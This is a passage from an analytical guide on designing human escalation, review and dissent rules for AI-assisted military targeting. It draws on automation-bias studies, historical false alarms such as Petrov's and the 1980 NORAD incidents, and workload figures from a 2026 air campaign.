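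As with targets, software should be able to send a draft back but not clear it. An analyst who disagrees with a flag should be able to overrule it by giving a one-line reason, or people will start writing to satisfy the tool's checks. Managers should keep the tool's scores out of performance reviews for the same reason.

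## Writing escalation rules

A standing order to "refer doubtful outputs to a superior" leaves an analyst on the night shift to decide what counts as doubtful, which superior to wake, and what to do with the target if nobody answers. A usable escalation rule has six parts, shown here with an invented example.

| Part | Question for the drafter | Example for a night shift |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | What obliges someone to refer? | Only the AI has identified the object as a launcher |
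| Sender | Who must do it? | The analyst reviewing the detection |
| Recipient | Who decides, and who stands in for them? | The duty imagery specialist, then the deputy at headquarters |
| What to send | What does the recipient need to see? | The original image and its time, any second source, the analyst's own view |
| Deadline | How long does each step take? | Five minutes to send, 15 to answer |
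| Default | What happens if nobody answers? | No nomination for attack; the drone keeps watching |

The person who receives an escalated case needs something the sender lacks, such as another sensor, more expertise or the power to change the plan. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) warn in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that badly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. They also distinguish oversight of single outputs in real time from oversight of how a system performs across many tasks. An imagery specialist can resolve a doubt about one detection, but an analyst who suspects that the model itself has gone wrong should refer the problem to someone who can take the model out of use.

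Referrals about the system could go to integrators, whom Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2026) describe in *Integrators at war*. Integrators fit an AI system into an organisation and mediate between its developers and its users. They shouldn't decide on targets, though. In *AI, Automated Systems, and Resort-to-Force Decision Making*, Erskine presents the sociologist Jenny Davis's argument that high-stakes decisions need experts in the subject, and that people with mainly technical skills can't replace them.

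Sender and recipient must also see the same information. On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command (SAC), which controlled America's nuclear bombers, showed missiles heading for the United States. Hart and Goldwater (1980), in *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System*, told the Senate that a faulty circuit was putting 2s in place of zeros in messages from NORAD, the North American air defence command. SAC rang NORAD, where officers saw no missiles but could not see what their own equipment was transmitting. NORAD later added a display to show them. An analyst who refers a detection should therefore send the image along with the description.

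### If nobody answers

Drafters tend to leave out the default, which is what happens if nobody answers, because they assume that somebody will. For a planned strike, the default should nearly always be to hold fire. A target such as a warehouse will still be there the next day, and waiting usually means losing a place in the flying schedule. Letting a strike go ahead unless someone objects works worst when the recipient is busiest, because every item they don't reach gets approved.

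Holding fire can be disastrous for a ship with a missile coming towards it. U.S. Air Force doctrine treats self-defence as a right inherent in all rules of engagement and weapon control procedures, so a unit keeps that right even if nobody answers its call. The doctrine leaves the defence of others to more detailed instructions, so a unit that works beside partner forces needs to check those instructions before it writes its default for unanswered calls.

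If nobody answers in time in a self-defence case, the decision should return to the commander on the spot, who may fire, turn away, send a warning or wait. Firing should not be the default. The crew of the USS Vincennes believed they were defending their ship when they shot down an airliner. The rule should also define self-defence by facts that an investigator can check later, such as who was under attack and how soon the weapon would have arrived.

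| Situation | Default if nobody answers | What the default can cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planned strike on a building | Hold until someone decides | A delayed attack |
| Moving target that threatens nobody at present | Hold fire and keep watching | The target escapes and may attack later |
| Attack on the unit, under way or imminent | The commander on the spot decides | Own casualties, or the death of someone misidentified |
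| Attack on a partner force | Do only what the rules of engagement already allow; warn the partner | Partner casualties |
| Urgent intelligence warning with a disputed judgment | Send it on time and state the dispute | A false alarm |

Some defaults can give people more time to decide by preparing for action without committing to it. During the 1980 alarm, SAC sent bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. According to a record in the National Security Archive, SAC did this even when it knew the data were ambiguous, so that the bombers could survive if the attack was real. In a targeting cell, the equivalent might be to move a drone or ready a weapon without releasing it.

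Preparations need a stop order as well. According to Hart and Goldwater, the Pentagon's duty officer called a higher-level conference that night partly to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. This automatically triggered other steps, and the Pacific Command's airborne command post took off after NORAD had confirmed that nothing was coming. An adversary watching the airfield could easily misread such a take-off. Whoever cancels an alarm should have a list of everything it started.

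### Choosing the triggers

Some triggers concern the AI's output, some the situation and some the person doing the work. The wording and numbers below are illustrations.

| Trigger | Possible wording | Recipient |
|---|---|---|
| Output: low confidence | Staff confirmed fewer than nine in ten recent detections with a similar score | Imagery specialist |
| Output: conflicting sources | A second sensor shows something else | Analyst with access to all sources |
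| Output: unknown provenance | Nobody can name the model version or the original source | System manager or partner's liaison officer |
| Situation: untested conditions | There is snow, and testers used only summer images | System manager |
| Situation: expected civilian harm | The damage estimate exceeds the commander's limit | The commander authorised for that level |
| Situation: risk of conflict escalation | The target is within five kilometres of a third country's forces | Joint headquarters |
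| Person: disagreement with the AI | The analyst and the software identify the object differently | A second analyst who has seen neither answer |
| Person: expired qualification | The analyst's certificate has lapsed | Another qualified analyst |
| Person: overload | More than 15 items are waiting, or the analyst has worked ten hours | Shift supervisor |

Only some of these referrals go up the chain of command. A colonel can't identify a vehicle under snow any better than the analyst can, and an analyst whose certificate has expired should refer the case to a colleague with a valid one. A rule for overload needs a trigger that someone else can see, because exhausted people often misjudge how tired they are.

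An escalation rule based only on the AI's confidence score misses the errors the model makes with high confidence, although software can apply such a rule automatically. Suppose a model produces 1,000 detections. It gives 900 of them a score of 0.9 or more, and 45 of those are wrong. Of the 100 with lower scores, 30 are wrong. A rule that escalates everything below 0.9 catches at most 30 of the 75 errors. The other 45 go through with high scores, which make an analyst less likely to question them.

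A trigger attached to an output also can't respond to something the AI has missed. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which students flew a simulated aircraft and watched its gauges, some with an automated aid and some without. The aid failed to announce six events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. A unit therefore needs a trigger from outside the system, such as a patrol reporting a launcher that the map doesn't show.

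Before the 1980 alarms, SAC's duty officer had instructions to alert the bomber force on any indication of a missile attack. Afterward, SAC required the officer, in most conditions, to first compare NORAD's data with data coming directly from the sensors. During the alarm, that comparison would have shown missiles on one display and none on the other. The same change suits AI detections, with escalation triggered by a mismatch between the AI's output and evidence that doesn't depend on it, however high the score.

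### When is a referral worth the delay?

A referral costs time and doesn't always catch the mistake. Let *p* be the chance that an output is wrong, *L* the cost of acting on a wrong output, *c* the share of errors that the higher reviewer would catch, and *D* the cost of the delay. Without a referral, the expected loss is *p* × *L*. With one, the loss falls to *p* × *L* × (1 − *c*), but the unit also pays *D*. Referring is worthwhile if the reduction is larger than the cost of the delay:

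*p* × *L* × *c* > *D*, or *p* > *D* / (*L* × *c*)

Suppose an error does 100 units of harm, the reviewer catches half of all errors and the delay does 2 units of harm. The threshold is a 2 / (100 × 0.5), or 4 percent, chance of error, so the unit should refer an output even if it is 95 percent likely to be right. Out of 100 outputs exactly at the threshold, four would be wrong. The reviewer would catch two of them, preventing 200 units of harm, and the 100 delays would also do 200 units of harm.

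A reviewer who catches few errors raises the threshold.

| Share of errors the reviewer catches | Refer if the chance of error is above |
|---|---|
| 90% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 4% |
| 10% | 20% |
| 2% or less | Never worth the delay |

People who want faster decisions are right about the bottom rows. A signature from a reviewer who catches almost no errors mostly adds delay. A unit should either drop the signature or give the reviewer better evidence, because keeping it only to look careful is worse than either option.

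The threshold also depends on how much harm the delay does. If the target is a building that can't move and the harm from waiting is only 0.2, the unit should refer anything with more than a 0.4 percent chance of error, which is nearly everything. If the target is a launcher about to leave and the harm from waiting is 20, the threshold is 40 percent. Reviewers' mistakes also raise the threshold. If the reviewer in the original example also blocks 5 percent of correct strikes, with a harm of 20 each, the threshold rises from 4 to about 6 percent.

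Staff should do this arithmetic before a shift, not during it, for each type of target, and turn the results into a short list of what to refer. They should estimate the chance of error from the unit's own record of checked outputs in similar conditions, not from the model's score. The share of errors a reviewer catches is harder to estimate, so staff should try several values until the unit has measured it. If 20 percent and 80 percent give the same answer, staff can write the rule without a more precise figure.

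Any rule about when to refer an output weighs civilian deaths against lost minutes. Some officers will object to putting the two on one scale, but writing down the numbers at least lets a commander or a lawyer challenge them. The formula determines only whether another person should review an output. An output below the threshold still needs the usual verification, and the law's limits on civilian harm still apply. An analyst who thinks a detection is probably wrong should reject it without referring it.

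The formula is of little use for the most serious decisions. Müller and colleagues point out that nobody can establish what would have happened if a state had not gone to war, so an AI system's bad advice about going to war is almost impossible to prove wrong. Without a way to count errors, nobody can choose a sensible value for *p*. This is a reason to refer decisions by category, as the border trigger in the table does, whenever they could widen a conflict.

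### A second person's approval

The Australian commander had 90 seconds to decide on a partner's recommendation, and the procedure did not require anyone else to agree. The Cove proposes a "second pair of eyes" rule for such strikes. Each unit would set a threshold based on the damage estimate's category, the probability of civilian harm or whether a partner supplied the recommendation. It would also set the second person's rank and role, the maximum delay and the form of the record. Of the six parts above, the proposal lacks a default and a list of what the second person must see.

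Two-person rules owe their good reputation largely to nuclear weapons. During the Cuban missile crisis in 1962, the captain of a Soviet submarine became convinced that war had begun and wanted to fire a nuclear torpedo. Three officers aboard had to agree, and one refused, according to a press account in the National Security Archive. Such a rule guards against one person's panic or malice, but it is less clear that it guards against a machine's mistake when both people trust the machine.

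Skitka and colleagues tested this in the NASA research with 48 students working alone and 96 working in pairs. All of them used an automated aid that missed six events and gave six wrong instructions. The researchers told them that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map on the same screen were always right, so the students could check the aid at a glance. In each pair, a "pilot" pressed the buttons while a "co-pilot" helped watch the screen and also worked through multiplication problems.

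Adding a second person made no measurable difference. Across all groups, participants missed an average of 1.85 of the six unannounced events and followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions. Displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction didn't help either. People trained specifically on these two kinds of error followed an average of 2.59 wrong instructions, compared with 3.84 for those given ordinary training and 3.31 for those told only that they must verify. The specific training did not reduce the number of missed events. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick drew the same conclusions in the published version of the study.

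The participants were students, and a comparison of 48 pairs with 48 individuals could miss a small benefit. The co-pilots were also busy, looked at the same display as the pilots and couldn't press anything themselves. The experiment suggests that a unit gains little by asking a busy colleague to watch the analyst's screen, as many second-person rules do in practice, but it doesn't show that a second reviewer is useless.

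An example with invented figures shows why separate evidence matters. Of 100 wrong detections, 20 are wrong because the image is out of date, which nobody could tell from the image itself. Two analysts, working independently, each catch 90 percent of the other 80. Together they miss about one of those 80 and all 20 of the outdated ones, so about 21 errors remain. A third analyst looking at the same image could remove at most one more, but a fresh image could expose the other 20.

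A second reviewer is independent to the extent that they meet these conditions:

- They see the original evidence, and where possible a source the first person didn't use.
- They write down their own answer before they see the AI's recommendation or the first person's verdict.
- They don't depend on the first person, or on whoever wants the strike, for their next appraisal.
- They have time set aside for the review and the power to stop the item.

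Telling reviewers they are accountable may not be enough. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a flight simulator and found that making them accountable had no significant effect on their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but careful pilots may be more likely to feel accountable. Pilots also tended to falsely remember seeing cues they had expected. Reviewers should therefore record what they see at the time, and nobody should reconstruct it after the strike.

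### Would a written rule have helped Stanislav Petrov?

On 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the duty officer at the Soviet centre that controlled early-warning satellites. A siren sounded and the computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. In an interview for BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013), he recalled that the system rated the alert's reliability as "highest". He correctly reported to headquarters that the alarm was false. An investigating commission reportedly found that the software had misread a signal in difficult lighting.

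People often cite this story as proof that judgment beats procedure, and Petrov's instructions do seem to have been bad. He said that the decision had to rest on the computer readouts. Radar operators had seen no missiles, but he said they counted only as a support service. No rule limited how long he could think before reporting. An officer who followed those instructions exactly would probably have confirmed an attack.

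The high reliability rating made Petrov more suspicious. The London think tank Chatham House reports that the system shouldn't have been able to give the top rating in the conditions that night. Petrov noticed this because he was an engineer who had spent weeks debugging the main computer, but he was on shift only because a colleague was ill. A rule that escalates only low-confidence warnings would have missed this one, and no service can count on having someone with the right expertise on duty.

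A better rule could have given an ordinary officer some of Petrov's advantages. It might have required the officer to compare the satellite alarm with radar before confirming it, and to report any mismatch. Radars pick up missiles later than satellites do, so an empty radar screen means little in the first few minutes. The rule would also have had to state when a missing radar track starts to count as evidence.

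Petrov's other reasons are harder to turn into a rule. He doubted that the United States would attack without warning, or with only five missiles. American officers reasoned similarly in 1980, when they noticed that the numbers on their screens didn't follow the pattern of a real attack. Hart and Goldwater asked whether anyone could write checklists for every possible scenario, and surely no one could. A rule can still include the question "Does this make sense as something an enemy would do?" and leave the answer to the officer.

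Petrov later put the odds that the alarm was real at 50-50, yet he reported it as false. A rule on what to send would have required him to report his uncertainty too. That might have alarmed his superiors, and some readers will be glad that no such rule existed. But an escalation system that works only if senders hide their doubts is badly designed, because the next sender may report an attack as real while hiding doubts about it.

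How much depended on Petrov is disputed. Chatham House writes that the false alarm could very easily have led to nuclear war. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, considers the danger somewhat exaggerated. The alarm apparently went up the whole chain automatically, and several command centres above Petrov would also have assessed it. Soviet procedure was to wait for nuclear explosions on Soviet territory before launching. On a warning alone, the leadership would probably have done no more than send a preliminary command that made a later launch order possible.

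Podvig has the stronger case on procedure, though he acknowledges that the surviving record is fragmentary. If he is right, the main protection that night was a default rule that an unconfirmed warning led to preparation at most, whoever was on duty. Petrov's judgment improved the information going up the chain of command, and the default would have limited the damage if his judgment or anyone else's had been wrong.

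### Dissent and the right to refuse

Petrov told the BBC that his colleagues were professional soldiers, trained to give and obey orders, and that any of them would have raised the alarm. Another Soviet incident suggests that soldiers can be more sceptical. According to Podvig, a malfunction in the mid-1970s sent about 30 command centres of the missile forces an order to go on combat alert. All but one recognised the order as a mistake and didn't carry it out. It isn't known how they could tell, or whether they would have dared to ignore a more plausible order.

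The Cove's article ends with a reminder to officers that "You can say no," but none of its five draft procedures covers how to do so. Without such a procedure, a sergeant who doubts a detection must either stay silent or appear to disobey.

The rules should separate dissent from refusal. A person who dissents records a disagreement, and the decision can still go ahead. A person who refuses withholds an acceptance, a piece of advice or an approval that the procedure requires from them. A clause covering both might read:

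1. Anyone whose acceptance, advice or approval a procedure requires may withhold it by giving one reason. They do not have to show that the AI is wrong.
2. The objection stays with the file, and the approver must read it before deciding.
3. The commander may ask one other qualified person to do the check and must show them the objection. If that person also refuses, only the next higher commander may allow the item to proceed.
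4. Anyone whose superior will not pass on an objection may send it directly to the legal adviser or to the next headquarters.
5. Nobody may punish an honest refusal, even if the AI turns out to have been right. For six months afterwards, an officer from another unit must review any disciplinary action against the person who refused.

The second paragraph might have brought an analyst's reported doubts about the school at Minab to the people who approved the strike. The third paragraph stops a commander from asking one analyst after another until somebody agrees.

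The last paragraph is needed because an organisation embarrassed by a correct refusal can usually find fault with the person's paperwork. Petrov received an official reprimand for mistakes in his logbook a few days after the alarm. He later said that if the authorities had decorated him, somebody would have had to take the blame for the faulty system.

Commanders may reasonably worry that, under such a clause, a nervous analyst could refuse everything or a dangerous target could escape because one person had doubts. The clause deals with the second worry by letting another qualified person do the check. If one analyst refuses often, the supervisor should talk with them and perhaps have them retrained, but should first find out whether the analyst was right. When the unit is under attack, people can object aloud and record the objection later.

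The protection should also cover someone who thinks the AI has wrongly ruled out a threat. An analyst who believes the software has discarded a real launcher needs the same route to the commander as one who doubts a detection. Otherwise staff will learn that it is safe to challenge the AI only when it reports a threat.

These escalation rules do not change a soldier's duty to refuse a clearly unlawful order, such as one to attack people known to be civilians. That duty exists even without a local rule, and a soldier does not need to fill out a form to refuse.

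### Too many referrals, or none

The American warning system of 1979 and 1980 had three tiers, each with more senior people. Duty officers held a missile display conference whenever the data needed an explanation. If the NORAD commander saw a possible threat, a threat assessment conference brought in people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. A missile attack conference would have included the president. Hart and Goldwater give the numbers:

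| Tier | January 1979 to June 1980 |
|---|---|
| Missile display conference, routine | 3,703 |
| Missile display conference, possible threat to North America | 147 |
| Threat assessment conference | 4 |
| Missile attack conference | 0 |

None of the four threat assessment conferences concerned an attack. The causes were a falling rocket body, simulated data in a live computer, a Soviet training launch and the faulty circuit. A conference can still be worth calling when there is no attack. A White House note in the National Security Archive describes a five-minute conference that began because the possible path of a Soviet missile included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. The writer thought that the duty officers might have avoided calling it, but that calling it was prudent.

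The system could handle thousands of alerts because junior officers dealt with nearly all of them. In *False Missile Alerts*, a memorandum to the president, Defence Secretary Brown (1980) explained that duty officers quickly dismissed most Soviet test launches and took precautions over only a few. If all 147 possible threats had gone to the Chairman, the later calls would probably have received less attention than the first. Even with the tiers, familiarity with false alerts caused problems. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing* quotes a State Department adviser who complained of a "complacency" about handling them "that disturbs me".

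In a targeting cell, the share of referrals that lead to a change is more informative than the total number. Suppose a duty officer receives 200 referrals in a month and sends every one back unchanged. The trigger may be flagging outputs that were fine, or the officer may be approving them without looking. To find out which, a supervisor can have someone recheck 20 of them against fresh evidence. If all 20 were correct, the unit can narrow the trigger or send those cases to a more junior specialist. If three were wrong, the officer is missing errors, and sending fewer referrals wouldn't fix that.

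A month without any referrals may mean that the escalation rule isn't working. If the unit's records suggest that about five outputs a week should meet a trigger, and these arise independently, even a single week with none would happen by chance less than 1 percent of the time (e⁻⁵ ≈ 0.7%). More likely, the analysts don't know the rule, can't reach the recipient or have learned that referring things annoys the boss. The supervisor can look for outputs that met a trigger and ask the analysts, without threatening anyone, why they didn't refer them.

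Estimates may also bunch at or just below a limit. If the rules require a second approval for damage estimates above two casualties, and the cell starts producing many estimates of exactly two, someone may be adjusting the estimates to avoid the call. Raising or lowering the limit would only move the bunching. The supervisor needs to recheck those estimates and find out why the staff are avoiding the second approval. The reason may be that it takes 40 minutes to get one.

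## Whether people have time to follow the rules

A rule that requires a 15-minute check won't work on a shift that has 20 seconds per target. A drafter can test whether a rule is workable in advance by multiplying the number of outputs by the minutes each check takes, then comparing the result with the staff time available. Deciding how many outputs to plan for is harder, because the figures people quote from the 2026 war with Iran measure different things.

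### What the Iran figures count

General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 2 March that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. CNN carried the briefing live, and its transcript, *Interview with Rep. Hakeem Jeffries (D-NY), Minority Leader* (2026), also records Caine describing months and in some cases years of planning against "this particular target set". Staff had therefore chosen many of the 1,000 targets long before US forces hit them. Some were small, since a target can be a single launcher or radar as well as a whole installation, according to Gulf News' *Day-and-night strikes hit 2,000 targets in Iran to crush IRGC*.

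The meaning of the 1,000-target figure changed as writers repeated it. Kane and Chaudhry write that Central Command used AI to "generate and prioritize" roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But according to Responsible Statecraft, the Washington Post reported that Maven had proposed "hundreds". Comparisons with earlier wars also conflict. CSIS calls the first day a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, which implies about 100 targets a day. Kane and Chaudhry say the tempo was more than double that of the opening of the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which implies a figure in the hundreds 14 years before Project Maven began.

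The campaign total comes from US Central Command (CENTCOM), whose *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet* (2026) lists "13,000+" targets struck by 6 April, the 38th day. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* calls these 13,000 "airstrikes", and Kane and Chaudhry, who link to that article, call them "total strikes". The counts aren't interchangeable, because several missiles may hit one target and one aircraft may hit several targets.

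A rough daily pace can be calculated from Gulf News's figure for the first four days and two CENTCOM fact sheets, *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) and *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026).

| Days of the campaign | Total targets struck by the end | Average per day in that period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | More than 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2–4 | Close to 2,000 | About 330 |
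| 5–13 | About 6,000 | About 440 |
| 14–29 | More than 11,000 | About 310 |
| 30–38 | More than 13,000 | About 220 |

The first day's total was about three times the campaign's daily average of 340. Rules that base staffing on the average will leave too few people on the day when mistakes are most likely.

The total of 13,000 also includes 4,000 dynamic targets, which appeared once aircraft were already in the air, according to Caine (reported in Lopez, 2026, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready*). That is about 105 dynamic targets a day. Staff could in principle have checked many of the other 9,000 before the aircraft took off.

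CSET traces the comparison between the XVIII Airborne Corps's 20-person targeting cell and a team of 2,000 to a demonstration several years ago, before the Iran war. Tech Brew applied it to Iran, writing that AI "apparently" reduced the number of people needed there to about 20. The figure is the size of a targeting team, and it doesn't show how many people staffed the Iran campaign or how long anyone spent on a target.

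### From minutes per check to people per shift

Suppose, as an illustration, that 1,000 targets need a check in one day and each analyst can spend ten hours checking.

| Length of check | Total time | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 250 hours | 25 |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 9 |
| 20 seconds | Under 6 hours | 1 |

Checking the targets takes one person at 20 seconds each, the time Israeli officers reportedly described for Lavender, and 25 people at 15 minutes each. If analysts refer a tenth of the targets to senior officers and each referral takes ten minutes, the referrals add nearly 17 hours of work for those officers.

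Even 25 analysts may be too few, because they also spend time on alerts they reject. If 27 percent of alerts are correct, as in the earlier example of a model searching for rare targets, analysts must review about 3,700 alerts to find 1,000 real targets. At 15 minutes per alert, that takes 93 analysts.

A cell of 20 people working ten hours each has 200 hours of labour a day. Spread over 1,000 targets, that is 12 minutes per target in total for checking, choosing weapons, legal advice and approval. Kane and Chaudhry also cite a book's claim that Maven has raised the pace to 5,000 targets in a day. At that pace, the same cell would have less than two and a half minutes per target.

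The workload is much smaller if staff check fixed targets beforehand. At 15 minutes each, the 105 dynamic targets on an average day take about 26 hours to check, which is work for three analysts. Allowing for false alerts at the same rate raises this to ten. A large headquarters would have to plan for this, but it could find ten analysts, so the campaign's totals don't show that it was too fast for careful checking.

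### Why averages hide the queue

A team can have enough staff for the day but too few for a particular hour. In another illustration, five analysts can together complete 20 checks an hour, and 160 targets arrive during a ten-hour shift, which is four-fifths of what they can handle. If the targets arrive at even intervals, 16 an hour, there is almost no waiting.

Now suppose a satellite pass brings 70 targets in the first hour, and ten arrive in each hour after that. The total is still 160. At the end of the first hour, 50 targets are waiting, and the last of them will wait another two and a half hours before an analyst opens it. The backlog lasts until the end of the sixth hour. A mobile launcher at the back of the line will probably have left by the time an analyst checks it. The analysts will know that, and they will start cutting their 15-minute checks short.

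Referrals have the same problem, and there are fewer people to receive them. If they arrive at random and vary in length in the way that queueing models usually assume, one officer's average queue is

average wait = average length of a referral × *ρ* / (1 − *ρ*)

where *ρ* is the share of time the officer is busy. With 100 ten-minute referrals a day and one officer always on duty, *ρ* is 0.69 and the average wait is 23 minutes. The table adds a second officer, for whom the formula is longer.

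| Referrals a day | Officers on duty | Share of time each is busy | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 69% | 23 minutes |
| 130 | 1 | 90% | 93 minutes |
| 100 | 2 | 35% | Under 2 minutes |
| 130 | 2 | 45% | Under 3 minutes |

A 30 percent rise in referrals makes the wait four times as long. Even at 100 referrals a day, a single officer would miss a 15-minute deadline on about 63 percent of them, so the default for unanswered calls would apply in most cases. The threshold for referring an output also rises as the queue grows, because each referral then causes a longer delay.

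The second officer would have nothing to decide for about two-thirds of the shift, so an efficiency review might well cut the post, and the waits would return.

### USS Vincennes

In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 while fighting Iranian gunboats. The airliner had been in the air for about seven minutes. According to the US military's investigation, the captain decided to fire less than four minutes after he first considered the aircraft a possible threat.

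Somebody had identified the airliner as an F-14 fighter. The investigators concluded that, under stress, crew members then unconsciously distorted the data to fit the attack they expected, reporting that the aircraft was descending while the Aegis system showed it climbing. The display made this mistake easier because the large screens did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. A sailor had to read its altitude from a small display, remember the number and compare it with the next one.

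More time would have helped only if someone had used it to check the altitude again. The captain of the USS Sides, a frigate nearby, judged that the same aircraft was not a threat. The other captain was also fighting gunboats at the time. One case can't prove why the two captains differed, but it supports giving the second check to someone who isn't also in combat.

Waiting can be deadly too. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft hit the frigate USS Stark with two missiles and killed 37 sailors. The crew had tracked the aircraft but did not fire on it. A rule written only to prevent mistaken shootdowns like the one by the Vincennes could make a crew wait too long to defend its ship.

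### How much does time pressure add to automation bias?

No public experiment appears to have given some targeting staff 20 seconds and others 15 minutes to review the same AI outputs. The nearest evidence comes from the aircraft-identification experiments with West Point cadets and members of the public, who had only seconds for each aircraft. Those experiments measured the errors people made under time pressure, but they don't show how many of those errors the time pressure caused.

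In the NASA experiments, students with an automated aid missed events that they could have caught by glancing at a gauge, which suggests that lack of time isn't the whole explanation. Giving analysts longer to check may therefore help little if they spend the extra time looking at the same yellow box or doing another job.

A unit can still estimate whether a longer check is worth the staff time. Suppose 100 of 1,000 proposed targets are wrong, and analysts catch 20 of them with a 20-second look or 80 with a 15-minute check against separate evidence. The longer check takes about 244 more hours and stops 60 more errors, or about four hours of an analyst's time for each additional error stopped. If only ten of the 1,000 are wrong and the catch rates are the same, it takes about 41 hours for each. Spending roughly a week's work to avoid attacking the wrong place seems worthwhile, unless the delay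 itself is dangerous.

### The dispute over speed

Officials argue that AI gives people more time to think. *Written Statement for the Record* (Stanley, 2026) describes analysts who once spent 16-hour days watching drone video for small anomalies. Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told a House subcommittee that Maven's developers built tools to "amplify human judgment". Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the Iran campaign, wrote that humans would always make the final decisions on what to shoot, while AI could shorten processes from hours or days to seconds.

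They also argue that acting slowly gets people killed. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, told the same subcommittee that without a technological lead "American service members will pay the price in combat", according to Rev's transcript, *Military Innovation Hearing*. Global Security Review's *Why the “First AI War” is Still a Human Struggle* (2026), by Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau of the US Army, gives an example from 1991, when Iraqi crews fired Scud missiles and drove the launchers away before American forces could strike them, which left the crews able to fire again.

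Critics who testified to Congress on 16 September 2026 warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions, Oliverio reports. The hearing notice, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), names five witnesses: Amanda Klasing of Amnesty International USA, Anna Mysyshyn of the Institute for Innovative Governance, Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, and Joe Chapa, an ethicist at the University of Massachusetts Boston.

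Publications from earlier in the year give background to the warning. Feldstein (2026), in *The Unintended Consequences of Iran’s Asymmetric Strategy and America’s AI War*, expected the scale of AI-enabled warfare to test the limits of protecting civilians. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) describes how quickly militaries are bringing AI into life-and-death decisions, such as choosing targets, deciding how much force to use and judging likely civilian harm. Leaving little time for those decisions is hard to defend in planned attacks, where headquarters sets the pace, but easier to defend when the enemy sets it, as with a missile already in flight.

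Whether AI gives people more time depends on what commanders do with the time it saves. Suppose an analyst works 600 minutes a day and spends 50 minutes gathering data on each target and 10 minutes reviewing it, enough for 10 targets a day. Software then cuts the gathering time to 5 minutes.

| What the commander does | Targets a day | Review time for each |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the number of targets the same | 10 | 55 minutes |
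| Keeps the review time the same | 40 | 10 minutes |
| Asks for as many targets as possible | 100 | 1 minute |

Stanley's argument fits the top row, and the witnesses' warning fits the bottom one. Stanley says that targeting timelines fell "from days into seconds" and that the time to synchronise targeting in the region fell "from weeks to hours". Neither figure measures how long a person looked at the evidence, so the public figures from Iran don't show which row describes the campaign.

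Parts of Fecteau's article support each side. Fecteau insists that analysts, lawyers and commanders still review strikes, but also warns that reviewers may increasingly validate the model's logic instead of challenging it. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* quotes Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, who also fears that people will rely too much on the system and stop double-checking it.

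### What each remedy gives up

Checking targets in advance is the most efficient option for anything that can't move. Spread over 100 days, the 250 hours of checks on 1,000 targets come to two and a half hours a day. But the checks can be out of date by the time of the strike, which can matter a great deal, as it did at Minab, so the unit also needs to look at a new image of each target shortly beforehand. At three minutes per target, that takes 50 hours, or five analysts on the day. Some of the early work will be wasted because commanders will never attack every target on the list.

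More staff would shorten the queues, but qualified analysts are scarce, and a unit that hires enough people for its busiest hour pays some of them to sit idle the rest of the time. Commanders may also see the spare capacity as room for more targets.

A cap on nominations protects the time for each check. Five analysts who each complete 40 checks in a shift would accept no more than 200 candidates. The cap has to apply to candidates, because a limit on approved strikes would still let thousands of alerts into the queue. Capping candidates means giving up lawful targets that arrive after the limit is reached, and staff may fill the available places with whatever is easiest to find. The commander should decide which candidates get priority.

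Approving a class of targets in advance, such as rocket launchers in a set area with no civilians expected nearby, saves senior officers' time. If it removes 70 of the 100 referrals, it saves them nearly 12 hours. However, the commander loses the chance to ask whether a particular launcher is worth attacking that day. Analysts save no time, since they must still establish that the object is a launcher and that nobody is living beside it.

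Automated cross-checks save less time than they appear to, because a person still has to check the files the software doesn't flag. Software can put suspicious files at the front of the queue, fetch the newest image and display its date. If that cuts a 15-minute check to eight minutes without removing any steps, 1,000 checks take 133 hours instead of 250. A unit that also drops steps from the human check on unflagged targets is accepting the errors the software missed, and should know how many there are.

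Slowing down requires no new people or software, but a target may escape and go on to do harm. Delay usually matters little when the target is a warehouse, but it may be too dangerous when the target is a launcher aimed at a town.

Some members of Congress want to require one check on targets even when commanders are short of time. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) reports that three House members introduced a bill on 17 July. For five years, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Human Authority Over Autonomous Weapons Act* (2026) would require commanders or operators using autonomous or AI-enabled weapons for lethal purposes to verify each target against a second source, except in missile defence. The second source must be "not exclusively generated by artificial intelligence", so AI could have partly produced it. The bill does not provide staff to carry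 out the checks.

A local rule can combine several of these remedies. The numbers in this example are illustrations:

1. Staff complete every check on a planned target before it enters the strike schedule, and an analyst opens a new image in the last 24 hours.
2. The targeting officer staffs each shift for the busiest hour of the past month.
3. When more than 20 candidates are waiting, the targeting officer accepts no new ones, except against forces that are attacking or about to attack.
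4. Only the task force commander may lift that limit, and must first add qualified analysts or remove lower-priority candidates from the queue. The commander may not shorten the check.

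## Testing, recording and revising the rules

Staff who know every rule can still approve the wrong target. To find out whether the rules work, a commander has to watch people apply them to AI outputs that include mistakes, and count how often they decide correctly.

### Exercises that contain errors

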